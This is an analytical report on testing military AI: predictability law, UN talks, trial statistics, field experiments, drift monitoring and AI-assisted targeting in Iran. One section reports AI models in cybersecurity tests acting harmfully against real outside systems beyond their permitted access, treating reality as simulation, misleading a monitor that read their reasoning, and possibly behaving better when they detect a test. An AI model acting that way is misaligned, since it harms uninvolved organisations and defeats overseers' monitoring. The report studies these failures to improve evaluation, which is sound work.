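Critics can object that no weapon is fully predictable. Artillery shells scatter and guided missiles lose their targets, yet both are lawful if soldiers use them properly. The ICRC asks only that users be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and gives no figure. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that if states took up the ICRC's recommendations, the debate would turn to what terms such as "unpredictable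 autonomous weapon" mean.

The laws of war already depend on judgements of degree. Commanders have no formula for deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Limits on use can also make a vague question about predictability specific enough for test data to help answer it.

Suppose a loitering munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 500 for a mobile radar. If two civilian vehicles pass beneath it during an hour over empty desert, the chance that it attacks at least one of them is about 0.4 per cent. If 600 pass during six hours beside a town, and the mistakes are independent, the chance is about 70 per cent. The munition and its test score are the same in both places, but a reviewer could reasonably allow the first use and forbid the second.

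This example supports the ICRC's limits on time, area and the presence of civilians more than it supports a ban on a type of technology. The proposed ban partly allows for this, since it covers weapons that are unpredictable because of how people use them as well as those unpredictable by design. An outright ban is easiest to defend for a weapon that keeps learning after launch, because by the time it reaches the town it may make more mistakes than the one in 500 that testers measured.

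### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. The ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General urged states to finish negotiating binding rules by 2026.

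The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument. The governments will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding.

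*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the conference, reports that the wording was weakened during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still included the words "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. The experts can still propose a ban on unpredictable weapons, but the mandate no longer names prohibitions as part of the result.

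The United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already governs these weapons. Most participating governments disagreed. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, puts their number at 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though Jurist more cautiously describes these states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a "significant step forward", but the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. On 24 November its president argued before the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the fighting beyond human control (ICRC, 2026).

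Russia's position has some merit, because the ICRC derives most of its proposals from existing law. If that law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, a treaty might seem to add little. The ICRC answers that written limits would tell developers what they may build before they have spent money on it. Its best precedent is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which every country could comply with fully because none had yet fielded them. Governments tried restricting landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, but most did not agree to ban those that target people until 1997, after mines had already done enormous harm. Autonomous weapons are somewhere between these cases, since armed forces already use the simpler kinds but have fielded few of the most unpredictable.

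Løvold thinks supporters of binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. They would not need Russian or American consent, but a treaty without Russia and the United States would not bind those countries. The ICRC acknowledges this problem with mines, which military powers have been reluctant to give up before their potential enemies do. A country that joined could also worry about facing less restricted opponents, although a weapon that its own commander cannot predict endangers friendly troops too.

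The experts' mandate runs until the end of 2028, and any binding protocol would then need a further decision by consensus. In the meantime, unless supporters agree a treaty elsewhere, each government's own lawyers will decide whether a new weapon is predictable enough, mostly using whatever test data its armed forces give them.

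## How well test results predict behaviour in the field

Lawyers reviewing a new weapon, officials deciding whether to field it and commanders sending it on a mission all use test results to predict how it will behave. Supporters of independent testing trust these predictions more than supporters of quick fielding do, and the statistics support each side on a different kind of claim. A modest number of trials can show how often a system does its ordinary job, but ruling out a rare and dangerous failure can take thousands.

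### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a supplier says that its software makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 uses, and testers see no errors in n trials. If the trials are independent and the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would get through n trials without an error less than one time in twenty. Testers need about 3,000 trials without an error to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, or about 4,750 trials if one error occurs.

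Less demanding claims need far fewer trials. About 30 trials without an error are enough to show an error rate below one in ten, so a range test with 1,000 trucks could easily show whether software finds nine in ten of them.

These bounds hold only for the mix of conditions in the trial. If testers spread 3,000 trials evenly over ten conditions, such as desert, snow and fog, and see no failures, each condition has 300 trials and a bound of about 1 per cent. The software could fail in snow ten times as often as the supplier says, and the testers would still have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in the snow trials. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 in every condition would take 30,000 trials.

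A change in the mix of conditions can also make a correct average misleading. Project Maven's overall accuracy of about 60 per cent fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. Suppose a fifth of the test images came from bad conditions and the software scored 30 per cent on them. To average 60 per cent overall, it must have scored 67.5 per cent on the rest. In a theatre where conditions are bad half the time, the same software would average about 49 per cent.

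Testers can correct for a different mix of conditions in the field if they have a score for each condition and know how often each will occur, but they cannot correct for a condition they never tested. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 an experimental Air Force target-recognition program performed well until conditions changed subtly. It was then right about 25 per cent of the time, while its own confidence rating was 90 per cent. A system's confidence scores can be wrong for the same reason as its answers, so they are a poor substitute for trials in new conditions.

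### Repeated runs and long chains

Running a planning aid ten times on the same problem costs much less than writing ten problems, so test teams are tempted to do a lot of it. But if the problem happens to suit the software, all ten runs will probably go well. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per scenario, and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If r is 0, repeats are as informative as new scenarios, and if r is 1, they add nothing. With 300 scenarios, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs give about as much information as 545 independent ones. If none failed, they would support an upper bound on the failure rate of roughly 0.55 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

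Testers can't estimate r, the correlation between runs, from a record with no failures, because runs that all succeed look the same whether or not they are correlated. They have to assume a value or estimate it from something that varies, such as a quality score. Repeating a scenario still shows how much a language model's answers change from run to run, but it can't replace testing a wider range of scenarios.

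Errors also build up when an agent works in many steps, as in the earlier chain of twenty. If each of 50 steps succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole chain succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. If software or a person catches and repairs half the errors, the figure rises to about 78 per cent. To reach 95 per cent without correction, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time, and demonstrating that for one step would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Testing the whole chain usually takes less work. About 370 independent runs would measure a success rate near 60 per cent to within five percentage points.

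### Getting more from fewer trials

Testers have several ways to stretch a limited number of trials, and each depends on an assumption that AI may violate.

In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once in a planned pattern, so that each trial helps to answer more than one question. In *Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues*, Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues (2024) had soldiers search simulated infrared scenes for a person carrying a rifle. A marker on the display pointed exactly at the target in some trials and was off by 1, 3 or 5 degrees in others, and some trials had no marker. With five kinds of cue, three distances, five crowd densities and eight target positions, testing every combination would have needed 600 trials per soldier. The researchers halved this to 300 by placing the target on only one side for each angle from the centre. They then divided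 the 300 trials between two groups, so each soldier did 150.

This saved three quarters of the work, but it assumed that a target on the left is about as hard to find as one on the right. That is reasonable for people turning a camera, but even this assumption might not be safe for a learned recogniser, because most of the vehicles in its training images could have been facing the same way.

Combinatorial coverage is a way of choosing trials so that they include every combination of a few settings. Suppose terrain, weather, target type and jamming each have three settings. There are 81 full combinations, but nine well-chosen trials include every possible pair of settings. The tester has to assume that no fault needs three settings at once. If a fault appears only when snow, a decoy and heavy jamming coincide, the nine trials have a one in three chance of including that combination. Even then,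 a single trial may miss a fault that occurs only some of the time. The method can also show which combinations a dataset lacks. Freeman and Kerr (2024), in *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems*, describe research for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation that included work on a tool for exploring how well data cover the conditions of interest.

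Simulation can supply events that are too rare, costly or dangerous to stage. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* to Congress (2026) says live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and calls for rigorous comparison of simulated predictions with physical tests. Without that comparison, extra simulated runs give false precision. A million runs can measure the failure rate inside the simulator almost exactly, but if the only check is 50 live trials, all without failure, the real rate could still be as high as 6 per cent. Jordan and Sparrow caution that simulation may not be practical for some learned models, though it can help testers choose which live trials to run.

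They are more hopeful about formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to prove that certain kinds of fault cannot happen, and so remove the need for some trials. A proof that the convoy aid never sends a truck over a bridge too weak to carry it would cover every route, including untested ones. But the proof assumes the bridge data are correct, and an engineer would struggle to write a similar rule for "does not mistake an ambulance for a radar vehicle".

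In adversarial testing, a team imitates an enemy and tries to make the system fail. This is the quickest way to find out whether a serious fault exists, but it doesn't measure how often the fault will appear, because the team looks for the worst inputs. If the team finds nothing, the reliability of that result depends on the team's skill, its knowledge of the enemy and the time it had.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

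In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH, in which companies built AI planning tools and military staff worked on the same kind of problem using traditional methods. In DASH-2, developers had two weeks to write software that matched aircraft and weapons to a set of targets. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that not all of the AI plans would have worked. The errors were subtle, such as not choosing the right kind of sensor for the weather.

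An official release from the U.S. Department of War was more positive, calling the software's accuracy "on par with human performance". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* pointed out the contrast in tone. The two accounts are compatible if many of the staff's plans would also have failed, but checking this would require the staff's success rate.

The release also shows that a large number of outputs can provide little evidence. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour, but to only about 20 problems. With 300 solutions per problem and a correlation of 0.5 between solutions to the same problem, the 6,000 provide about as much evidence as 40 independent solutions. The correlation may well have been high. One change to a single algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more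 than 90 per cent, so at least two thirds of the invalid ones had a common cause.

In September 2025, DASH-3 produced a much more favourable result. Six companies and an Air Force team brought tools, and staff came from the United States, Canada and Britain. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article by Henley, reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the staff's. The tools took less than a minute, and the staff took about 19 minutes.

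Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the staff's normal training, including electronic warfare and the protection of a drifting ship. The staff had to learn about 20 pages of new material and work under pressure with unclassified substitutes for their usual data. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written briefings into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

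The 97 per cent is also the highest score among several tools, so luck may have inflated it, as with the contractor who picked the best of twenty versions. The published accounts give the percentage but not the number of plans. If the tool got 32 plans out of 33 right, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 84 per cent.

The simulation could not fully represent weather in any of the experiments, although weather was the source of Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2. In DASH-3, organisers added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This tests whether a tool can replan around a closed airfield, but not whether it takes into account which sensors don't work through cloud. DASH-3 is good evidence that AI can plan quickly from well-prepared data, but weak evidence of how it would perform when the data are late, contradictory or false.

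### An Army test of target recognition

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps compared software, analysts and the two together in a test of finding targets in satellite images. Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's AI targeting work, gave the results in October 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI*.

| Who searched | Reported result |
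|---|---|
| Software alone | 44 per cent precision |
| Analysts alone | About 85 per cent precision |
| Software suggesting where analysts should look | More than 95 per cent |

The time fell from more than 320 minutes to about an hour. This is a better design than a test of the software alone, which would have suggested that the software was useless. But O'Callaghan did not say how many images or targets the test used. The final figure also may not measure quite the same thing as the others, since he described it as success in identifying "what to look for". The result is too vague to predict how the same team would do over another country or in another season.

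A more recent Army exercise had a different weakness because it tested AI target recognition on vehicles used to train it. During Ivy Sting 2, a live-fire exercise in November 2025, soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division used the AI with a prototype command system. They had spent the previous week training the models on the old vehicles that gunners shoot at on the range, according to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025). The system then identified one of those vehicles as a tank, which led to a fire mission. The division's commander said the system was good at identifying one target and would next have to tell several apart.

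The exercise showed that a label can travel from a sensor to a gun. It is very weak evidence of how well recognition would work in war, because enemy tanks move, hide and look different from rusting hulks on a familiar range. Nobody involved claimed otherwise, but the distinction will soon matter. After a larger trial of the command system in July 2026, Defense Daily's *Army Readies To Scale NGC2* reported that senior officials were preparing to field it more widely.

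### Two Navy accidents in trials

During a Navy test off California in July 2025, an uncrewed boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another uncrewed boat hit the stalled boat, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea, had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, in a separate test, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical treatment.

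Reuters obtained videos of the collision and cites an anonymous source with direct knowledge, who blamed both accidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The companies and the Navy declined to comment.

Only that April, the Navy's drone-boat office had publicised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats. A successful demonstration shows that the boats can do something once, and the later accidents don't contradict it. But the accidents do suggest that problems can arise between components that each work well alone. The assumption that such components will also work well together is one of eight that Richard and colleagues warn about. To find such faults in advance, testers would have to put different companies' boats and software in the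 water together and deliberately make one of them break down.

We can't calculate a failure rate from these accidents either, because the Reuters account doesn't give the number of outings. Two serious accidents in 50 outings would be alarming for a fleet meant to move in swarms, while two in 5,000 might compare well with crewed boats. Supporters of realistic testing can fairly count the accidents as a success, since the trials revealed the faults before the boats were used in a war, though boats were damaged and there was a very lucky escape.

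### How users change the result

The Army's comparison shows that people using the software can score much higher than the software does alone. They can also lose much of the benefit by relying on the software too much or too little.

Suppose 3 per cent of the plans a tool suggests are bad. An alert officer who catches 80 per cent of the bad plans lets through 6 in every 1,000 suggestions, while a tired officer who catches 20 per cent lets through 24. With the same software, the headquarters with the tired officer acts on four times as many bad plans. An officer who distrusts the tool and redoes every plan by hand loses the time it was supposed to save.

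Analysts can also over-rely on software by checking only what it flags. O'Callaghan explained that analysts using the software no longer had to search 700 square kilometres of imagery, because it showed them where to look. They could easily reject its false alarms, but they had little chance of noticing a target it had not flagged. If the truck-finding software finds 94 per cent of trucks, even careful analysts who check only its suggestions will find at most 94 per cent.

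Experiments with soldiers show that the benefit of target cues depends heavily on their accuracy. Graybeal and colleagues describe an earlier study in which exact cues helped people find targets at every distance, especially distant ones. Slightly inaccurate cues made little difference at close range but slowed people more as the error and the distance grew. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024) adds that imperfect target recognition can increase false alarms and fix people's attention on what the display highlights. A trial with short distances and accurate cues would therefore overstate the benefit to a unit working at longer distances with less accurate cues.

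Trust can also grow quickly during a trial. A first lieutenant who joined DASH-3 as a sceptic told Henley that she trusted the AI more because some of its plans were "about 80% solutions" and so a good starting point. That is sensible if she keeps checking the other 20 per cent. As DOT&E points out, surveys are often the only way to measure workload, fatigue and frustration. But asking people whether they trust a tool does not show whether they catch its mistakes.

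Testers can measure this directly by mixing wrong suggestions with correct ones and counting how many of the wrong ones users accept and how many of the correct ones they reject. The wrong suggestions have to be rare. If one in five is wrong, users soon become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in the field, where the tool might go a week without a mistake. But rare errors require a long trial. At an error rate of 3 per cent, a team would need more than 3,000 suggestions to observe 100 errors. Users also need their normal workload. In an older experiment for the Army Research Laboratory, Chen and Terrence arranged this by having one person work as both gunner and robot operator while receiving imperfect cues through touch and sight.

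### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, AI models under test acted on the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described four such incidents that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. They involved four models and seven test runs, all in exercises from the same outside partner. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. None was a military system. Two were released models, one was an early version of another released model, and one was an internal research model. All ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

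One lesson is that staff should test the range itself by checking from outside that a system cannot get out, using a method that does not rely on what they have told the system. They also need to monitor runs live. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic found the incidents only by searching its records afterwards. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained the fourth incident.

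The incidents also show that a test can predict behaviour poorly when it omits the kind of situation an agent later meets. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious because they had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. Missions in war often turn out to be impossible as ordered, and testers who give an agent only solvable tasks will not learn what it does when it should give up.

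Anthropic then built simulated versions of the situation. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. Those rates probably overstate the danger, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might act more carefully in a real setting, or they might misclassify it as a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did. Tests could also understate the danger, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in the field.

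Instructions affected one of the models more than realism did. When researchers replayed part of the incident involving Claude Opus 4.7, it acted against the outside company's system about 69 per cent of the time. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed this. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the figure to about 23 per cent, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. So if testers write clearer limits into their instructions than a hurried staff officer would, they will see safer behaviour than units get in the field.

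Evaluators should also judge such systems by what they do and be suspicious of their explanations. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic made a similar mistake in July, when it took the models' stated beliefs largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that judgement in September after a fuller analysis.

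### What would settle the question

None of these records includes a forecast from a test and a measurement of the same version in the field. Supporters of either view can therefore find examples that suit them. A matched comparison would need four things:

- a frozen version of the software, so that nobody compares one release with another;
- a written forecast before deployment, with a score for each condition, which analysts can later reweight to match the conditions units actually met;
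- field records of the inputs, the system's answers, what the users did and the version in use;
- an independent way of finding out what was really there.

Missed targets are the hardest to measure. A unit may discover a false alarm when it sends someone to look, but it rarely hears about a truck that the software missed. To find those trucks, analysts would have to search a random sample of the footage, including stretches where the software reported nothing. If the software found 94 per cent of trucks in the range trial and its true rate in the field was 90 per cent, analysts would need about 700 independent trucks from both the range and the field to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

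Armed forces may already have some of the data needed to compare test results with performance in the field. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House counted more than 13,000 American strikes in the first 38 days of the 2026 war. Media reports cited in *Beyond Targeting*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describe the Maven Smart System as central to maintaining that pace. Critics blamed over-reliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. To test that charge, investigators would need to know what the software recommended for each target, what the staff changed and what the weapon hit. The number of strikes alone can't show whether Maven did better or worse than its tests predicted.

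The Director's office now plans to use data from the early operational use of new systems in its assessments, and to work with companies on building diagnostics into their software. Those records could be compared with test results if the office also keeps the original test data and the exact version of the system that produced them. Comparing the two for one system would reveal little about others, but with a dozen systems, testers could begin to see which kinds of trial predict field performance well, for instance whether scores on hidden images are a better guide than results from exercises with live crews. Until then, it is safest to apply a test result only to the version, conditions and users tested, and drift after fielding is a further reason for caution.

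## Whether evaluation can continue while units use the system

A system that passed its tests can get worse in service, or the war can change in ways the tests didn't cover. Nearly everyone therefore wants evaluation to continue after fielding. Kane and Chaudhry write that generative models have made "test now, deploy forever" obsolete, and supporters of quick fielding would agree. The two sides disagree about whether evidence from use can replace tests that weren't run beforehand. As with early fielding, the answer depends largely on how soon someone would notice a mistake.

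### The cycle, step by step

Before units receive the truck-finding software, testers record a baseline. In the range trial, version 3 found 94 per cent of the trucks, and about 22 per cent of its reports were false alarms. The testers also keep the exact software, settings and images, because nobody could repeat the measurement without them.

Once the software is in service, the unit logs the footage, the software's report, the software version and how the crew responded. Analysts compare these logs with the baseline. They rarely know what was on the ground, so they rely on substitutes such as the share of reports that crews reject. If crews reject 120 of the next 400 reports, or 30 per cent, something has probably changed, since chance would usually keep the figure within about four percentage points of the baseline 22 per cent. The cause may be something other than the software, such as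 enemy decoys or a new crew that is more suspicious.

Somebody has to decide how big a change should trigger an alert. If 40 units each check 400 reports a week and the threshold is four percentage points, chance will trigger about two alerts a week across all the units. Raising the threshold to six points reduces this to about one every nine weeks. But if the share of false alarms in the reports had risen to 26 per cent, a single unit would take five weeks on average to notice at that threshold. Analysts who pooled the logs of all 40 units would see the rise in the first week, which is a good reason to do this work above unit level.

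Confirmed drift is one trigger for re-testing. Others, such as a supplier's update, a new camera or a move to a new theatre, require no statistics to detect. After a trigger, the commander restricts the software to conditions that the old evidence still covers, goes back to an earlier version or stops using it. Testers then measure performance again and record a new baseline. The responsible authority approves the system, narrows its use or withdraws it.

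Going back to an earlier version works only if somebody has kept it and practised the switch. In *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems*, a briefing for Pentagon testers, Pomales and Charnetzki (2025) advise checking that the design requirements include activity logs, a procedure for deciding when to retrain and a way to swap models. If a programme has no swap procedure, they want it to demonstrate a swap during live testing so that testers can see whether swapping would disrupt operations.

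Existing rules assign only some of these jobs. In the United States, for example, the programme manager must set re-test criteria. Lugo and Davis found that programme offices buying software have to interpret much of the rest for themselves. The table shows one way to divide the work that would fit people's existing duties.

| Step | Unit | Service | Ministry or department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a baseline | Provides typical users for the trial | Test agency measures and stores the approved version | Sets out what a baseline must include |
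| Log inputs and outputs | Crew keeps logging on and notes its corrections | Programme office collects the logs | Sets rules for secrecy and storage |
| Compare and detect drift | Reports odd behaviour | Analysts outside the programme pool the logs | Compares results across services |
| Apply re-test triggers | Reports any new place or task | Programme manager proposes triggers and the test agency checks them | Reviews triggers for high-risk systems |
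| Restrict or roll back | Commander can stop use at once | Programme office restores the earlier version | Warns other services that use the same model |
| Approve again | Takes part in the new tests | Fielding authority decides | Decides the highest-risk cases |

Agents need a different kind of baseline because their behaviour varies so much from run to run. Richard and colleagues suggest running an agent many times on the same task, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and recording how widely its steps vary. In service, a monitor can watch for unusual sequences of steps. When it finds one, testers can replay the run using recorded responses instead of live ones, change one item in the agent's memory and see whether the behaviour changes. This could trace a bad recommendation to a guess stored in memory, such as one about a fishing boat. It requires the system to record the source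 of each memory when storing it, which few deployed systems do.

Even a complete trace can fail to show whether an agent's change in priorities was correct. An agent that suddenly puts air defence ahead of supply may be responding correctly to new intelligence or misinterpreting the commander's intent, and its output would look the same either way. An officer who knows that intent has to judge. Restoring an earlier version of the agent's memory also discards everything it has learned since, including the true sightings.

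### Run-time limits

Monitoring usually finds a fault after it has affected several missions. A run-time limit is meant to prevent harm during the mission. A simple component, which engineers can test thoroughly, tracks the AI and takes over if the AI is about to leave a safe range. Testers then don't have to predict everything the AI might do within that range.

Many American F-16 fighters already carry a component like this to protect their human pilots. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the component rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control.

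The US Air Force Test Pilot School applies a similar idea to AI in the X-62A, a modified F-16. In 2023, machine-learning software flew the aircraft in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard the X-62A. If the experimental software exceeds set limits, the aircraft disengages it and gives control to the safety pilot, who can also disengage the software at any time. Engineers could therefore fly new versions without first proving that each was safe in every manoeuvre.

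The calculation behind such a limit can be simple. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 200 metres a second and needs 400 metres of height to pull up. If a monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft can fall 20 metres between checks, so the monitor must take over with at least 420 metres left, plus a margin for errors in the map.

This works because instruments can measure height and speed, engineers know how the aircraft will move, and climbing is nearly always safer than hitting the ground. Target selection is harder because no instrument measures whether a truck is military. If a simple, trusted component could identify military trucks, the army would use it instead of the AI. Holding fire is a safe fallback for the people in the truck, but it may be fatal for a ship's crew facing an incoming missile. Planning is also hard to monitor, since a terrible plan may not break any rule that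 a monitor could check.

Software can still block strikes outside a boundary, after a set time or on listed protected sites, however confident the AI is. The list does not protect a school that nobody has added to it. Richard and colleagues recommend this kind of check for clear limits but not for mission goals, which commanders state too loosely for anyone to prove that a system meets them. The checks also take time, and one person the researchers interviewed described a trade-off between speed, accuracy and cost.

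### A new model every 30 days and a test that takes 45

Under the Pentagon's 30-day target, new models could arrive faster than testers can examine them. Suppose a supplier releases a new model every 30 days, starting on day 0, and a full test campaign takes 45 days. A single team testing every version in turn would finish the first on day 45 and the twelfth on day 540, 210 days after its release. Two teams taking alternate versions could keep up, but units would still get each model 45 days after its release. An army that can't afford a second team, or can't wait 45 days, has three choices.

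The team could test only every second model. Units would then get the first on day 45 and the third on day 105, so the model in use would always be between 45 and 105 days old. Every version that units receive would have had a full test, but units would use models with known faults for longer, including security holes that an enemy may have read about. Each switch would also bring two rounds of changes at once.

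Testing only what changed is much quicker. Testers run the old and new versions on the same stored images, and they must compare individual results as well as totals. If the old version finds 940 of 1,000 trucks and the new one finds 950, the new one may have picked up 40 that the old one missed but lost 30 that it found. If all 30 were under camouflage nets, a unit whose enemy uses nets should keep the old version.

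The bigger risk is that nobody knows what an update changed. A supplier of ordinary software can list the altered lines of code, but a new language model may differ from the old one in every part. Testing the new version on stored images also doesn't show how crews will react to the way it behaves.

The third choice is to release the model in stages. One headquarters might use it for 15 days before the others, giving it 50 tasks a day, or 750 in all. A serious fault that occurs once in 1,000 tasks has about a 53 per cent chance of appearing in those tasks. If staff recognise only one such fault in five, the chance that anyone reports it is about 14 per cent. The first headquarters also takes a risk on behalf of the rest, and until the release is complete, neighbouring staffs may get conflicting plans from different versions.

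Staged release is reasonable for office work such as drafting reports. For targeting, a fully tested older model is usually safer than a partly tested new one, unless the new one fixes a dangerous fault in the older one.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how hard it is to learn from a system's use during a war. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported on 5 March that American forces had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours. The two 24-hour figures measure different things, since a system can propose a target that nobody strikes.

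Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said that Maven had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* describes the same total as 13,000 airstrikes, although one target may take several strikes. The Arms Control Association says the 13,000 included more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. None of these figures measures how often the AI was wrong.

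The Pentagon also reported that use of Maven rose month to month by 38 per cent on unclassified systems and 89 per cent on classified ones. At one point, users were using about 20 billion tokens a day (tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process). The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use had produced. Stanley said that his office was testing its algorithms diligently and that people and machines checking each other could reduce mistakes. That may be true, but the usage figures are not evidence for it.

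Even Pentagon analysts would struggle to measure accuracy during a campaign like this. A satellite image of a burnt-out building can show that a weapon hit where its crew aimed, but not whether the building was the right target. Finding that out may require someone on the ground months later, and it may never happen. If each check took an analyst two hours, checking 340 targets in a day would take about 85 analysts working eight hours each, and checking the first day's 1,000 would take 250. In a war, many of those analysts would be busy looking for the next targets.

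Logs from units using the system may not reach the people who analyse them. Jamming can cut off a unit's communications, and a drone's records may be lost if it crashes. Logs that do get back are often classified, so the company engineers who could fix a fault may not have clearance to see them. Developers then hear mainly about highly public mistakes, which are unlikely to be typical.

One such mistake happened on the first day, when two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Reports put the death toll between 150 and 175, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but delayed a related intelligence review, according to CNN reporting relayed in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.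 In July, members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

The Pentagon had still not released its review when Bloomberg described the findings in September, so no official inquiry had publicly established what went wrong. Officials involved in the review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed. That claim is weaker than Erfan's headline and does not mean that AI chose the school as a target.

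凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, adds that intelligence staff had identified the site as military years earlier. In 2019, analysts noticed that its use had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

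If this account is right, monitoring for drift would probably not have helped. The software need not have changed, and the record of the site was already wrong when the campaign began, so a comparison with the baseline could have looked normal. A test before fielding might have exposed the problem. Testers could have planted outdated records among current ones, then counted how many Maven flagged and how many the staff caught themselves.

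### Who controls the updates

A baseline is of little use if the supplier can change the system without telling anyone. The changes a supplier can make depend largely on where the model runs. A company that runs a model on its own servers can alter the model, its filters or its standing instructions overnight. If the government keeps a copy on a network that the company cannot reach, the company can only offer a new version. The June 2026 memorandum requires the government's approval for material changes, but companies and officials could still disagree about whether a change is material, for instance if a new filter blocks one request in 1,000.

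Who controls military AI was central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued, partly from its own tests, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. In effect, the company was setting part of the model's operating envelope, which the Pentagon considered its own job. In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

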